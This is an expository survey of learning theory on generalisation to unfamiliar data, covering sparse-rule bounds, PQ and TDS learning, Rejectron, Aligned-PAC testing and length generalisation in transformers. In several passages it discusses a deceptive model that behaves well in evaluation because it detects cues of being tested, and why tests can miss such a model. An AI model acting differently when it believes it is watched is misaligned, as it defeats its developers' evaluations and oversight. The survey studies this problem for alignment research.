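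A learned rule can fail on new data even if the features that f uses stay the same. In the corner-pixel example, f uses only x, but the bad rule also uses the corner, and a change in the corner makes it wrong every time. A learned rule can also fail when each feature keeps its own distribution. Suppose two features are each 1 half the time, in both training and testing, but are always equal in training and always opposite in testing. If the true rule outputs the first feature and the learner outputs the second, the learner is right on every training example and wrong on every test example.

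The theorem works where the older bound fails because the theorem considers only one pair of rules, the true one and the learned one. Sparsity means that at most 2k features must keep the same distribution, and it reduces the number of examples required. It doesn't ensure that the learner finds the right rule. Allowing only 1-sparse rules excludes x XOR y, but if 2-sparse rules are allowed, both rules fit, and each has a guarantee for different test distributions. The sparser rule can also be the wrong one. If every cat in the training photographs wears a collar and no dog does, a rule that checks for a collar uses one feature, while a rule based on ears, muzzle and eyes uses three.

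A second version of the theorem uses the weight ratio to allow the relevant features to change somewhat. If the ratio on those features is at least r, the learner needs roughly 1/r times as many examples. This can be a large increase, because small changes multiply. Suppose f and h use ten yes-or-no features between them, which are independent coin flips in training and always "yes" in testing. Each feature alone has a weight ratio of 1/2, but the ten together have a ratio of 1/1,024, so the learner needs over a thousand times as many examples.

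### How much sparsity saves

The number of examples depends on the VC dimension of the k-sparse rules, which Aaronson and colleagues bound by 4d + 10k ln n. For example, linear rules on five features (k = 5), which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, have VC dimension d = 6. With n = 1,000 features to choose from, the bound is 4 × 6 + 50 × ln 1,000, or about 369. With a million features, it is about 715, which is less than twice as large.

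For 5% error and a VC dimension of 715, the 1989 formula by Blumer and colleagues gives about 920,000 examples. For a linear rule that could use all million features, it gives about 1.3 billion. The figure of 715 comes from the bound 4d + 10k ln n, which is loose. We can get a tighter bound by counting directly, using the inequality that the proof of the looser bound starts from. There are 2^D ways to label D points. For one choice of five features, linear rules can produce at most C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,6) of them, where C(D,i) is the number of ways to choose i points from D. Multiplying this sum by the number of choices of five features gives the most labellings that all the sparse rules can produce. The VC dimension can't exceed the largest D for which this product is at least 2^D.

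| Number of features | VC dimension of all linear rules | Published bound for 5-sparse linear rules | Bound from direct counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 254 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 369 | 70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 715 | 124 |

With fewer than about 310 features, the published bound is worse than the bound we get by ignoring sparsity. This is because the published bound has loose constants. Direct counting shows that sparsity helps even with 100 features.

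A guarantee for every sparse rule that fits the data also doesn't help us find one. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five features from a thousand, so trying them all is slow, and the number grows rapidly as the rule uses more features. Aaronson and colleagues focus on how much data is enough, and mention efficient algorithms as a topic for future work.

### Rules that depend on a few directions

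Whether a rule is sparse depends on how we describe the input. A photograph's average brightness is a single number, but it depends on every pixel. The first layer of a network often mixes its inputs in a similar way, so a rule that depends on one feature before the mixing may depend on every feature after it.

Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to "subspace juntas", rules of the form g(Wx), where W turns the n input numbers into k weighted sums and g uses only those sums. Average brightness needs only one sum. The guarantee is the same as before, except that the distribution must now stay the same along the directions that the true and learned rules use. It can change in any way at right angles to those directions.

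A guarantee is hard to get because there are infinitely many directions to choose from. Suppose g(z) is 1 when the whole-number part of z is odd and 0 when it is even. A class that contains only this rule has VC dimension 0, because it can label each point in only one way. But if the learner may choose the direction along which to measure z, the VC dimension becomes infinite. Take points at distances 2, 4 and 8 along a line, and suppose we want the labels 1, 0 and 1. Choose a direction whose angle to the line has cosine 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. The three values of z are 1.25, 2.5 and 5, with whole-number parts 1, 2 and 5, so g gives the labels we wanted. The same method can give any labels to any number of points spaced this way, so we would learn nothing about new data from fitting the training data.

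Aaronson and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring g to combine a fixed number t of yes-or-no tests, each of which checks the sign of a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. Classifiers built from ReLU networks have this form. The VC dimension is then at most

2 × (kn + t × C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) × log₂(12t(ℓ+1)).

For five directions, a thousand features and a single linear test, the bound is about 46,000, although the true VC dimension here is at most 1,001. A better bound might reduce the constants, but it would still depend on the number of features n itself instead of its logarithm, which Aaronson and colleagues show is unavoidable. The subspace version applies to more descriptions of the same data but loses most of the saving in examples. The theorem is also of little use for a ReLU network unless the network ignores all but a few directions in its input, and having the right form doesn't ensure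 that.

### When no rule is perfect

Real labels contain mistakes, and the true rule may not be sparse. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for this case, which learning theorists call agnostic. Let opt be the lowest training error that any k-sparse rule achieves, and let λ be the best joint error, as in the older bound. If h has the fewest mistakes on a large enough sample, then

test error of h ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

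where r is again a lower bound on the weight ratio. The relevant features are now those used by h and by the rule with the best joint error. The number of examples grows as 1/(r²ε²), instead of roughly 1/(rε).

Suppose the best sparse rule is wrong on 5% of the training data and 7% of the test data, and also has the lowest joint error. Then opt is 5% and λ is 12%, so opt + λ is 17%. If the relevant features haven't changed, the guarantee is an error of at most 17% plus ε. If r is 0.5, the bound rises to 34% plus ε, and if r is 0.1, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound no longer has a discrepancy term, but it still includes λ, and learning λ requires labels from the test distribution.

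### From California to Texas

Using US Census data from 2024, Aaronson and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether people in California earned over $50,000 a year, and tested it on people in Texas. Restricting the data to 30 common occupations left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They described each person by 711 numbers, such as age, hours worked, and a 0 or 1 for each possible place of birth. Only 287 of these belong to the standard version of the task, and many of the others may have little to do with income.

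The model was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed many of them to exactly zero, and a stronger penalty made the model use fewer inputs. Aaronson and colleagues tried 17 penalty strengths, with five random splits of the Californian data for each. Some of the results are below. Accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on people above the income threshold and its accuracy on people below it.

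| Inputs used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 164 | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Testing only on Californians would have shown almost no difference between the models with 164 and 702 inputs, but the one with 702 does over nine percentage points worse in Texas. The models with more than about 100 inputs also used inputs whose distributions differed more between the two states. This fits the theory, but Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They measured the change in each input separately, whereas the theorem is about the joint distribution, and they don't know which features the true rule uses.

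The table also suggests that sparsity isn't the whole explanation. Most of the fall in accuracy in Texas happens after the model is using over 600 inputs. Between the last two penalty settings, the number of inputs rises only from about 701 to 702, but accuracy in Texas falls from 79.0% to 77.3%. Weakening the penalty also lets the weights grow, so large weights on unreliable inputs may cause much of the fall. The best results came with about 102 inputs, which isn't sparse enough for the theorem to help much. For a linear rule that uses 101 of 711 inputs, the published bound on the VC dimension is about 7,000, while the bound that ignores sparsity is 712.

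### Knowing which features a network uses

To apply the theorem to a trained model, we have to know which features the model uses. In logistic regression, they are the features with nonzero weights. In a neural network, finding them is an interpretability problem that is hard in the worst case. We can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when a 3SAT formula is true and an extra feature z is 1. The output depends on z exactly when some input makes the formula true, so deciding whether a network uses a feature is at least as hard as 3SAT.

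A strict answer might not be useful anyway. An image classifier's output can depend at least slightly on every pixel, and the theorem then requires the joint distribution of all the pixels to stay the same, which leaves no distribution shift to study. If we ignore the features that hardly matter, the guarantee may no longer apply to the network. Suppose a sparse rule gives the same answers as the network on 99% of training inputs. The other 1% might be the only training photographs with a yellow corner, and the test photographs might all have one. To transfer the guarantee from the sparse rule to the network, we would have to show that the two also agree on the new data, which is the kind of guarantee we wanted in the first place.

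This matters most for the model that Aaronson describes, which behaves well in testing because it detects that it is being tested. Such a model uses signs of being tested as a feature, and the theorem doesn't cover it because that feature changes when the model is released. In the corner-pixel example, the red corner corresponds to the test.

The version of the theorem with the weight ratio suggests a partial remedy. Suppose 1% of the training prompts show no sign of being a test and otherwise resemble real prompts in every feature that matters. If all prompts after release are like that 1%, the weight ratio is 0.01, and the guarantee holds with roughly a hundred times as many examples. This is a good argument for realistic tests, but testers would have to know and remove every cue the model might use. They can't do that for a cue they are unable to produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.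 The theorem also assumes that the training prompts are labelled correctly and that the true rule is sparse, which are strong assumptions when the rule describes good conduct.

### Who decides what counts as a feature

Aaronson and colleagues apply their theory to a simple version of grue. Each input has two features, the time and the type of stone (emerald or sapphire). The "green" rule, that emeralds are green and sapphires blue, uses only the type of stone. The "grue" rule, under which the colours swap after a certain date, uses both features. A preference for sparse rules therefore selects the green rule.

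But we could replace the second feature with one that means "emerald" before the date and "sapphire" after it. Together with the time, the new feature carries the same information as the original pair. The grue rule then uses one feature and the green rule uses two. The subspace version doesn't solve this problem, because it only allows for features that are weighted sums of other features, and the new feature isn't one. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world comes to us already divided into the right features, as it does into sights and sounds, and don't claim to derive them.

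Goodman argued that we prefer "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in far more past predictions, which he called being better entrenched. This describes human practice, and it isn't obvious that training gives a network the same preferences. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and "is a cat" isn't a sparse rule about pixels. Something like "has pointed ears" would be a better feature, but the network has to learn it. If the network learns its features from the same examples it later uses to fit the rule, the theorem no longer applies as stated, because it counts the possible rules for features fixed in advance. Learning the features from separate data would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to show that the features keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs.

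It is also unclear how strongly trained networks favour sparse rules. In the census experiment, the model used few inputs only because of the penalty, and with the weakest penalty it used nearly all of them. The model was linear, so this result tells us little about networks. The experiments on singular learning theory suggest that networks can favour simple solutions early in training, but a simple solution needn't be sparse, as average brightness shows. Aaronson and colleagues suggest studying another possible preference, for rules that separate the two classes by as wide a margin as possible, but leave open whether it can help explain success on unfamiliar data.

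## The case for detecting unfamiliar data and testing on unseen requirements

The theorem about sparse rules holds only if certain features keep roughly the same distribution, and the learner doesn't check whether they do. Other researchers give the learner some unlabelled new data before it answers. No algorithm can always label such data correctly, as the example of the odd and even numbers showed, but a learner can sometimes detect when it can't determine the answer and decline to give one.

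### Declining to answer

In work on what they call PQ learning, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the learner labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q, which can be anything at all. The learner outputs a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to use h. Two probabilities must be small:

- the probability that a random test input is in S and h gets it wrong;
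- the probability that a random *training* input is outside S.

The second condition limits refusals in training, even though users care about refusals on the new data, because the learner may have to refuse all the new data if they have nothing in common with the old. The condition still rules out a learner that refuses every input, old and new. It also limits refusals on new data that are not too different. If no set of inputs is more than 30 percentage points more common in testing than in training, the refusal rate rises by at most 30 points.

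The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs to know which regions to reject. Suppose the true rule outputs 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 elsewhere, and all 1,000 training examples have the label 0. The interval, if there is one, must lie in one of the 1,001 gaps between or beyond the training points, and an adversary could put every test input in that gap. If the learner sees 1,000 test inputs, it can reject any gap that contains more than 50 of them and answer 0 elsewhere, which limits it to 50 errors. At most 19 gaps can contain that many, and the 19 most probable gaps together contain only about 9% of the training distribution on average.

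Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does something similar for any class of rules with a finite VC dimension:

1. Fit a rule h from the class to the labelled training examples.
2. Look for a rival rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a rival, reject all inputs on which it disagrees with h and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

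Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so the algorithm stops within 1/ε rounds. When it stops, at most a fraction ε of all the test inputs are both accepted by the algorithm and misclassified by h. If the fraction were larger, the true rule would be a suitable rival. If the algorithm rejects most of the test inputs, the error rate among those it accepts can be much higher than ε. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so by an argument like the one behind the classical theorem, it will seldom reject fresh inputs from the training distribution.

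This proof doesn't depend on why h is wrong, so it also covers a deceptive model. The intended rule agrees with such a model throughout training and disagrees with it wherever the model misbehaves. If the intended rule is in the class, then at most a fraction ε of the test inputs are both accepted by Rejectron and wrongly answered by h.

Rejectron gets its guarantee by refusing to classify some inputs, including some it would have classified correctly. In the corner-pixel example, the rules x and x XOR y agree on every training photograph and disagree on every photograph with a yellow corner. Whichever rule the learner picks, the other is a rival, so Rejectron rejects all the yellow-cornered photographs, even if the learner correctly picked x. If the class contained only 1-sparse rules, x would have no rival and Rejectron would accept everything. The learner therefore still relies on an assumption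 about the true rule. If the class is too narrow, it may not contain the true rule, and then the guarantee fails. If the class is as broad as that of large neural networks, there will almost always be a rival for inputs that look different from the training data, so Rejectron will almost always reject them.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data. For rectangles, which have VC dimension 4, the formula requires about 165,000 training examples and as many test inputs to keep the test error below 10% and the refusal rate in training below 5%, with 95% confidence. Loose constants account for some of that total, but the number of examples must grow as 1/ε², rather than roughly 1/ε as in ordinary learning. A misbehaviour rate of one prompt in a million would be far below any ε for which a developer could collect enough data.

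In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly capitals. It also worked against an adversary who found the classifier's mistakes and repeated them many times in the test set.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole data set

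Rejectron has to find the rule that best fits any given set of labels, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) made the task easier by letting the learner reject the test data as a whole. In this setting, called TDS learning, two conditions must hold with high probability. If the learner accepts, its rule must have an error of at most ε on the test distribution, and if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept.

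Their main algorithm compares averages in the training and test data. Suppose the training inputs are strings of independent random bits, written as 1 and −1. The product of any two bits then averages 0. If two of the bits are always equal in the test data, each may still average 0, but their product averages 1. The algorithm checks the averages of all products of up to k bits and rejects the test data if any is far from its training value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. With k = 4, it has to check about 4 million averages for 100 bits and over 41 billion for 1,000 bits.

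This works for any rule that always lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap on the training data is small. The average of a polynomial depends only on averages of products of features. If those averages match between the training and test data, the average squared gap must also be small on the test data, however strange the individual test inputs are.

The table gives some of their results for d features, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

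| True rule | Training inputs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with threshold 0 | Gaussian and similar | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Linear, with perfect labels | Gaussian | d^(log 1/ε) |
| Linear, with imperfect labels | Gaussian or random bits | d^(1/ε²) |
| Decision tree of size s | Random bits | d^(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone | Random bits | at least 2^d |

A rule is monotone if switching a feature on never changes the answer from 1 to 0. Ordinary learning of monotone rules takes time exponential in √d, so checking for a change in the data can be much harder than learning.

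All the fast algorithms assume that the training inputs have a convenient distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is probably necessary. A TDS learner that rejects after seeing m examples has distinguished the training data from the test data, so it must contain a way to guess which distribution a single input came from that beats chance by about 1/m. The proof combines many of these weak guesses to divide the inputs into regions, then decides separately for each region whether to answer. This turns any TDS learner for arbitrary distributions into a PQ learner.

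PQ learning for arbitrary distributions is as hard as reliable learning, which *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) describes as learning where one kind of mistake, such as a false positive, must be avoided. An efficient reliable learner, even for simple "and" rules, would solve a long-standing open problem that most researchers believe is intractable. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues found that a learner can learn linear rules efficiently, whatever the training distribution, if it can ask for the labels of inputs of its own choice before it sees the test data. A developer who asks people to judge invented prompts is doing something similar, though for rules that are far from linear.

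When the labels are imperfect, the usual TDS guarantee is a test error of at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is again the lowest training error in the class and λ is the best joint error. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) replaces this with a guarantee that omits opt. It requires that, for every rule f in the class, h disagrees with f on the test inputs at a rate no higher than f's training error plus ε. Applying this to the rule with the best joint error, and reasoning as for the discrepancy bound, gives a test error of at most λ + ε. In the earlier example of a sparse rule with 5% training error and 7% test error, the bound falls from 17% + ε to 12% + ε. The requirement on h can be checked without test labels, but they are still needed to know λ.

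### How far this is from deep networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. The running time is polynomial if the true function is a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (units with a smooth S-shaped activation function) and the training inputs are bounded and suitably well-behaved. For a broader class that includes ReLU networks, the running time is exponential, with an exponent that grows as k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers of weights. With 100 such units, a single hidden layer and ε = 0.1, that is around 2^20,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and each further layer doubles the exponent.

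These algorithms also train their own predictor by fitting polynomials, so they don't certify a network trained by gradient descent. But the check can in principle apply to one. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, recall a 2024 lemma that covers any classifier, including a deep network. It requires the averages of products of features to match between training and testing, both over all inputs and when counting only those the classifier labels 1. Then only the true rule, not the network, has to belong to a simple class. That is an improvement, but a small decision tree is unlikely to capture good conduct, and text doesn't consist of independent random bits.

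The same researchers extended the method to PQ learning. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for a polynomial that is much larger on the accepted test inputs than on the training inputs, and rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest. This gave much faster algorithms for several classes, including rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" with many terms. But errors in the labels weaken the guarantee considerably. If a single rule is wrong on 1% of both the training data and the test data, no rule does better, and the learner may refuse at most 10% of training inputs, the guaranteed error bound is 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1 = 21%, plus ε. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

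The TDS definition has its own weakness when applied to alignment. It doesn't require a learner to accept unless the two distributions are identical. Prompts after release never have exactly the same distribution as test prompts, so a learner could reject every real deployment and still satisfy the definition. "Tolerant" learners, which must also accept small changes in distribution, avoid this problem. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues show that their method provides one.

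### Agents that know when to stop

An AI agent takes many actions in a row, and one bad action can lead it into situations it has never seen. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to this case. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in the test environment. For example, a self-driving car might learn from a fleet that records every steering command, and then see only dashcam footage from a new city.

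The learner picks one policy that fits the expert's recorded actions, along with a small set of "validators", which are other policies that fit them equally well. It follows the chosen policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. To see why a few validators are enough, suppose we draw 19 of them from the same distribution as the unknown expert. By symmetry, the expert has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the first of the 20 to disagree with the chosen policy. The actual expert isn't a random draw, but a result from game theory extends the bound to any policy that fits the data.

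For deterministic policies, longer tasks don't require more demonstrations, provided the total cost of a run stays bounded. Applying Rejectron separately at each of 100 steps would take about 10,000 times as many demonstrations.

The guarantee counts only losses incurred before the agent stops, so it assigns no loss to stopping. This suits a car that can pull over in a blizzard better than an aircraft in flight. The guarantee also requires an expert who has already worked in the new environment, and nobody can supply one for tasks beyond human ability. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations instead of stopping. If lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, and under some standard assumptions, the agent eventually does as well on average as the best it could have done, and the share of steps on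 which it asks for help falls towards zero.

Refusal works differently for models that write text, where many answers may be acceptable. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that draws candidate answers from several models and abstains if none passes a random acceptance test within a set number of rounds. The algorithm's risk is comparable to that of the safest few models, even if nobody knows which ones those are, but it still needs at least some of the models to be safe.

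### Alignment as success on unseen requirements

All these methods assume that the training labels show what the developer wants. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) starts from the problem that a single measure of success rarely captures this. Suppose two driving models are trained to imitate people, and hazards make up 0.1% of the data. Model A has a loss of 0.099 on routine driving and 0.5 on hazards, while model B has losses of 0.100 and 0.01. B is much safer, but A has the lower average loss (0.0994 against 0.0999).

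In Aligned-PAC learning, the developer writes many requirements instead of one. Each has a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for the highest acceptable average loss. In the driving example, one requirement could cover only hazards and set a threshold of 0.05. Model A would fail it, however well it handled routine driving. The framework represents the intended behaviour as a probability distribution over requirements. The developer draws some of them for training and asks whether success on those extends to the rest, just as in ordinary learning theory one asks whether success on training examples extends to new examples.

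To measure this, let v be the amount by which a model's average loss on a requirement exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. The misalignment gap is

(average of v² over all requirements) − (average of v² over the training requirements).

If the gap and the second average are both small, the model does well on requirements overall. A small gap alone could mean the model does equally badly on both.

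Their first theorem gives the amount of testing needed to estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The developer draws 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and tests the model on 1/ε new examples from each, rounding both numbers up, then does the same with requirements drawn at random from the training set. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 3,506 draws of each kind with 10 examples per draw, or 70,120 examples in total. The size of the network doesn't affect these numbers, because the developer fixes the model before testing it.

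Half of the permitted error allows for an unlucky draw of requirements, and the other half allows for a bias that comes from squaring the measured violation, v. Suppose a model's loss on a requirement is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 1/2, so the true violation is 0. In a sample of 10 examples, the average loss will often exceed 1/2 by chance, and the measured v² averages 1/80. Drawing more examples from each requirement reduces this bias, but drawing more requirements doesn't.

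An accuracy of 0.1 is cruder than it sounds because it applies to squared violations. A model that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would score 0.09 and so fall within the limit. To guarantee an accuracy of 0.01, the theorem needs about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore give an improved estimator, which tests most requirements on very few examples and uses a smaller number of larger tests to correct the bias. The total number of examples then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that 1/ε² is the best possible rate. But because the constants in their proof are large, the estimator needs about 4 million examples for ε = 0.1, and it needs fewer than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

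Another of their tests, which accepts a model only if it passes every sampled requirement, looks more useful in practice. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples of each, a model whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. That takes only 2,100 examples. But a good model can fail by bad luck. If its true loss were exactly at the threshold on every requirement, it would have almost no chance of passing all 60, so it needs to do clearly better than the thresholds.

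### Combining models to meet every training requirement

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a way to train models, called proxy-boosting. It starts with equal weights on the training requirements and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
2. Test that model on fresh examples from every requirement.
3. Raise the weights of requirements on which it did badly and lower the others.

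The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it is used.

This works under two assumptions. Some single model must meet practically every requirement by a margin γ. And for any weights, the training procedure must find a model whose weighted loss is within ξ of the lowest possible, with ξ smaller than γ. The combined system then meets every training requirement with high probability, after a number of rounds that depends on ρ = γ − ξ. For 1,000 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 32,000 rounds. Each round trains a model, so this would be feasible only if training a model took very little compute.

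The result covers the system's average loss over its random choice of model, so some individual models may still violate requirements. It also covers only the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must learn from before it can be expected to meet new ones. A developer can test the finished system on fresh requirements, but if the developer changes the system because of the results, they need new requirements for the next test.

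### Which requirements, and which examples?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their framework "does not solve alignment in full", partly because someone has to choose requirements that capture what people intend. The theorems assume that these requirements are drawn independently from a distribution, and nobody has such a distribution for good conduct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model being tested. Thousands of requirements would be of little use if most were near-duplicates.

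The guarantee is also an average over requirements. Suppose one requirement in 10,000 concerns helping with biological weapons. A draw of 3,506 requirements has about a 30% chance of including it, and complete failure on it would add at most 0.0001 to the score. A developer who knows this requirement matters can give it more weight or test it separately, but can't do so for a requirement nobody has thought of. Each requirement also averages over its own examples, so a model that fails on one input in 10^18 would almost certainly pass.

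A more basic problem is that fresh requirements can't expose a deceptive model that recognises evaluations by some cue all the test examples share, though they can expose one that has merely learned to pass particular tests. The deceptive model will meet the fresh requirements as easily as the training ones, so the estimated gap will be close to zero whatever the model does after release. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only the distributions from which the testers draw their examples.

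Methods for detecting unfamiliar data could help here. A developer could collect prompts from real use, which need no labels, and search for a rule that tells them apart from evaluation prompts. If the search succeeds, the model may have found the same cue, and the developer should make the evaluation more realistic. A failed search would be weaker evidence that the model cannot tell them apart, because a capable model might detect a cue that the search missed. Before release, the developer would also have only prompts sent to earlier models, which may differ from those the new one will receive.

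## Whether theorems predict how real transformers behave on longer inputs

Many of the guarantees described so far concern learners that nobody would use to train a language model, such as one that searches a class of rules for all those that fit the data. Experiments are needed to show whether such theorems help predict how networks trained by gradient descent behave. The best test so far is length generalisation, in which researchers train a transformer on short inputs and try it on longer ones. No long input appears in training, so the weight ratio is zero and the theorems about overlapping data guarantee nothing.

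A transformer can in principle succeed on inputs longer than those it was trained on, because one set of weights can process inputs of any length. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) begins with a counting task in which the network is given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. But on addition, networks did no better than chance on problems only five symbols longer than any in training. A useful theory should predict which tasks transformers will still do well on when the inputs are longer.

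### Programs that a transformer can carry out

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A line of RASP can change every symbol separately, or it can gather information at each position from selected earlier positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues use a restricted version, RASP-L, which leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but not easily learn. For example, a RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first, but it can't divide a position by two to find the middle of the input.

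They conjecture that a transformer is likely to length-generalise on a task under three conditions:

- a single transformer can do the task at every length;
- a short RASP-L program does the task;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The underlying idea is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. This is a preference for simplicity, as is a preference for sparse rules, but the two can favour different rules. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to output 1 when all of its 20 input bits were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so the sparsest rule that fits ignores them. The transformer learned to check all 20 bits and was right on every test input, including those with a 0 among the last five. Checking for a 0 anywhere takes one line of RASP-L, and skipping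 five positions would make the program longer. Zhou and colleagues report that plain networks without attention don't behave this way, so what counts as simple depends on the type of network.

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is a more precisely defined relative of RASP, and its programs work by counting. This one decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

1. A(i) = the number of a's among the first i symbols
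2. B(i) = the number of b's among the first i symbols
3. M(i) = true if B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i), and false otherwise

The answer is the value of M at the last position. For the string abbaa, the program runs as follows.

| Position i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A(i) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B(i) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M(i) | true | false | false | false | true |

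A transformer can decide whether a string has more a's than b's using one attention head that spreads its attention equally over the string. The head computes the share of a's minus the share of b's, which is positive exactly when there are more a's, and the same weights work at any length. No C-RASP program can decide whether the number of a's is even, a task called parity.

### The theorem about an idealised learner

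*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner rather than for gradient descent. For each n, the learner chooses among transformers that have room for n symbols and treat an input the same way wherever it sits in that space. It is given the correct output for *every* input of up to n/2 symbols. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one with nearly the lowest possible complexity score. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the bits of precision, the sizes of various weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position.

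The theorem guarantees that the learner succeeds if some C-RASP program computes the target function. Success means that there is a length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the transformer chosen by fitting only inputs of up to n/2 symbols is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. The program can use positions only by looking back a fixed distance or by using a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions.

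The proof works by elimination. If a program exists, the complexity scores never exceed some fixed limit, and transformers within that limit can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong output on some input. Once n/2 reaches the length of that input, the learner rejects the algorithm, so eventually only correct ones are left.

To predict failures, Huang and colleagues also needed to show that some tasks have no C-RASP program. They proved that when a network covered by their theorem reads a string of 2N symbols, someone who has only the second half can work out everything the network does there from a message about the first half whose length grows only as log N. A count up to 1,000 fits in 10 bits, but copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000, so no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. C-RASP programs can't add long numbers either, because adding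 zero to a number means copying it.

Ordinary training falls far short of these assumptions. There are over 10^15 strings of 50 bits, and for most tasks Huang and colleagues trained on at most about 2 million examples. Gradient descent needn't find the least complex solution, and nobody added the complexity score to the loss. The theorem also doesn't specify how large N₀ is, and it doesn't rule out success on tasks that have no program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension in which the vocabulary can grow as well as the length, but the extension also relies on an idealised learner.

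### What trained transformers did

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks, continuing where possible until the models had mastered the lengths used in training. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was correct.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | 50 | Nearly perfect at 100 |
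| Most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 or more | Strong at 50 |
| Copying, only two symbols | No | Various | Failed |
| Addition | No | Various | Chance level when 5 or more symbols longer |
| Parity | No | Various | Chance level when 5 or more symbols longer |

The two copying tasks look almost identical to a person. If no symbol repeats, the network can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and copy the one that follows. With only two symbols, each occurs in many places, so the network has to track its exact position.

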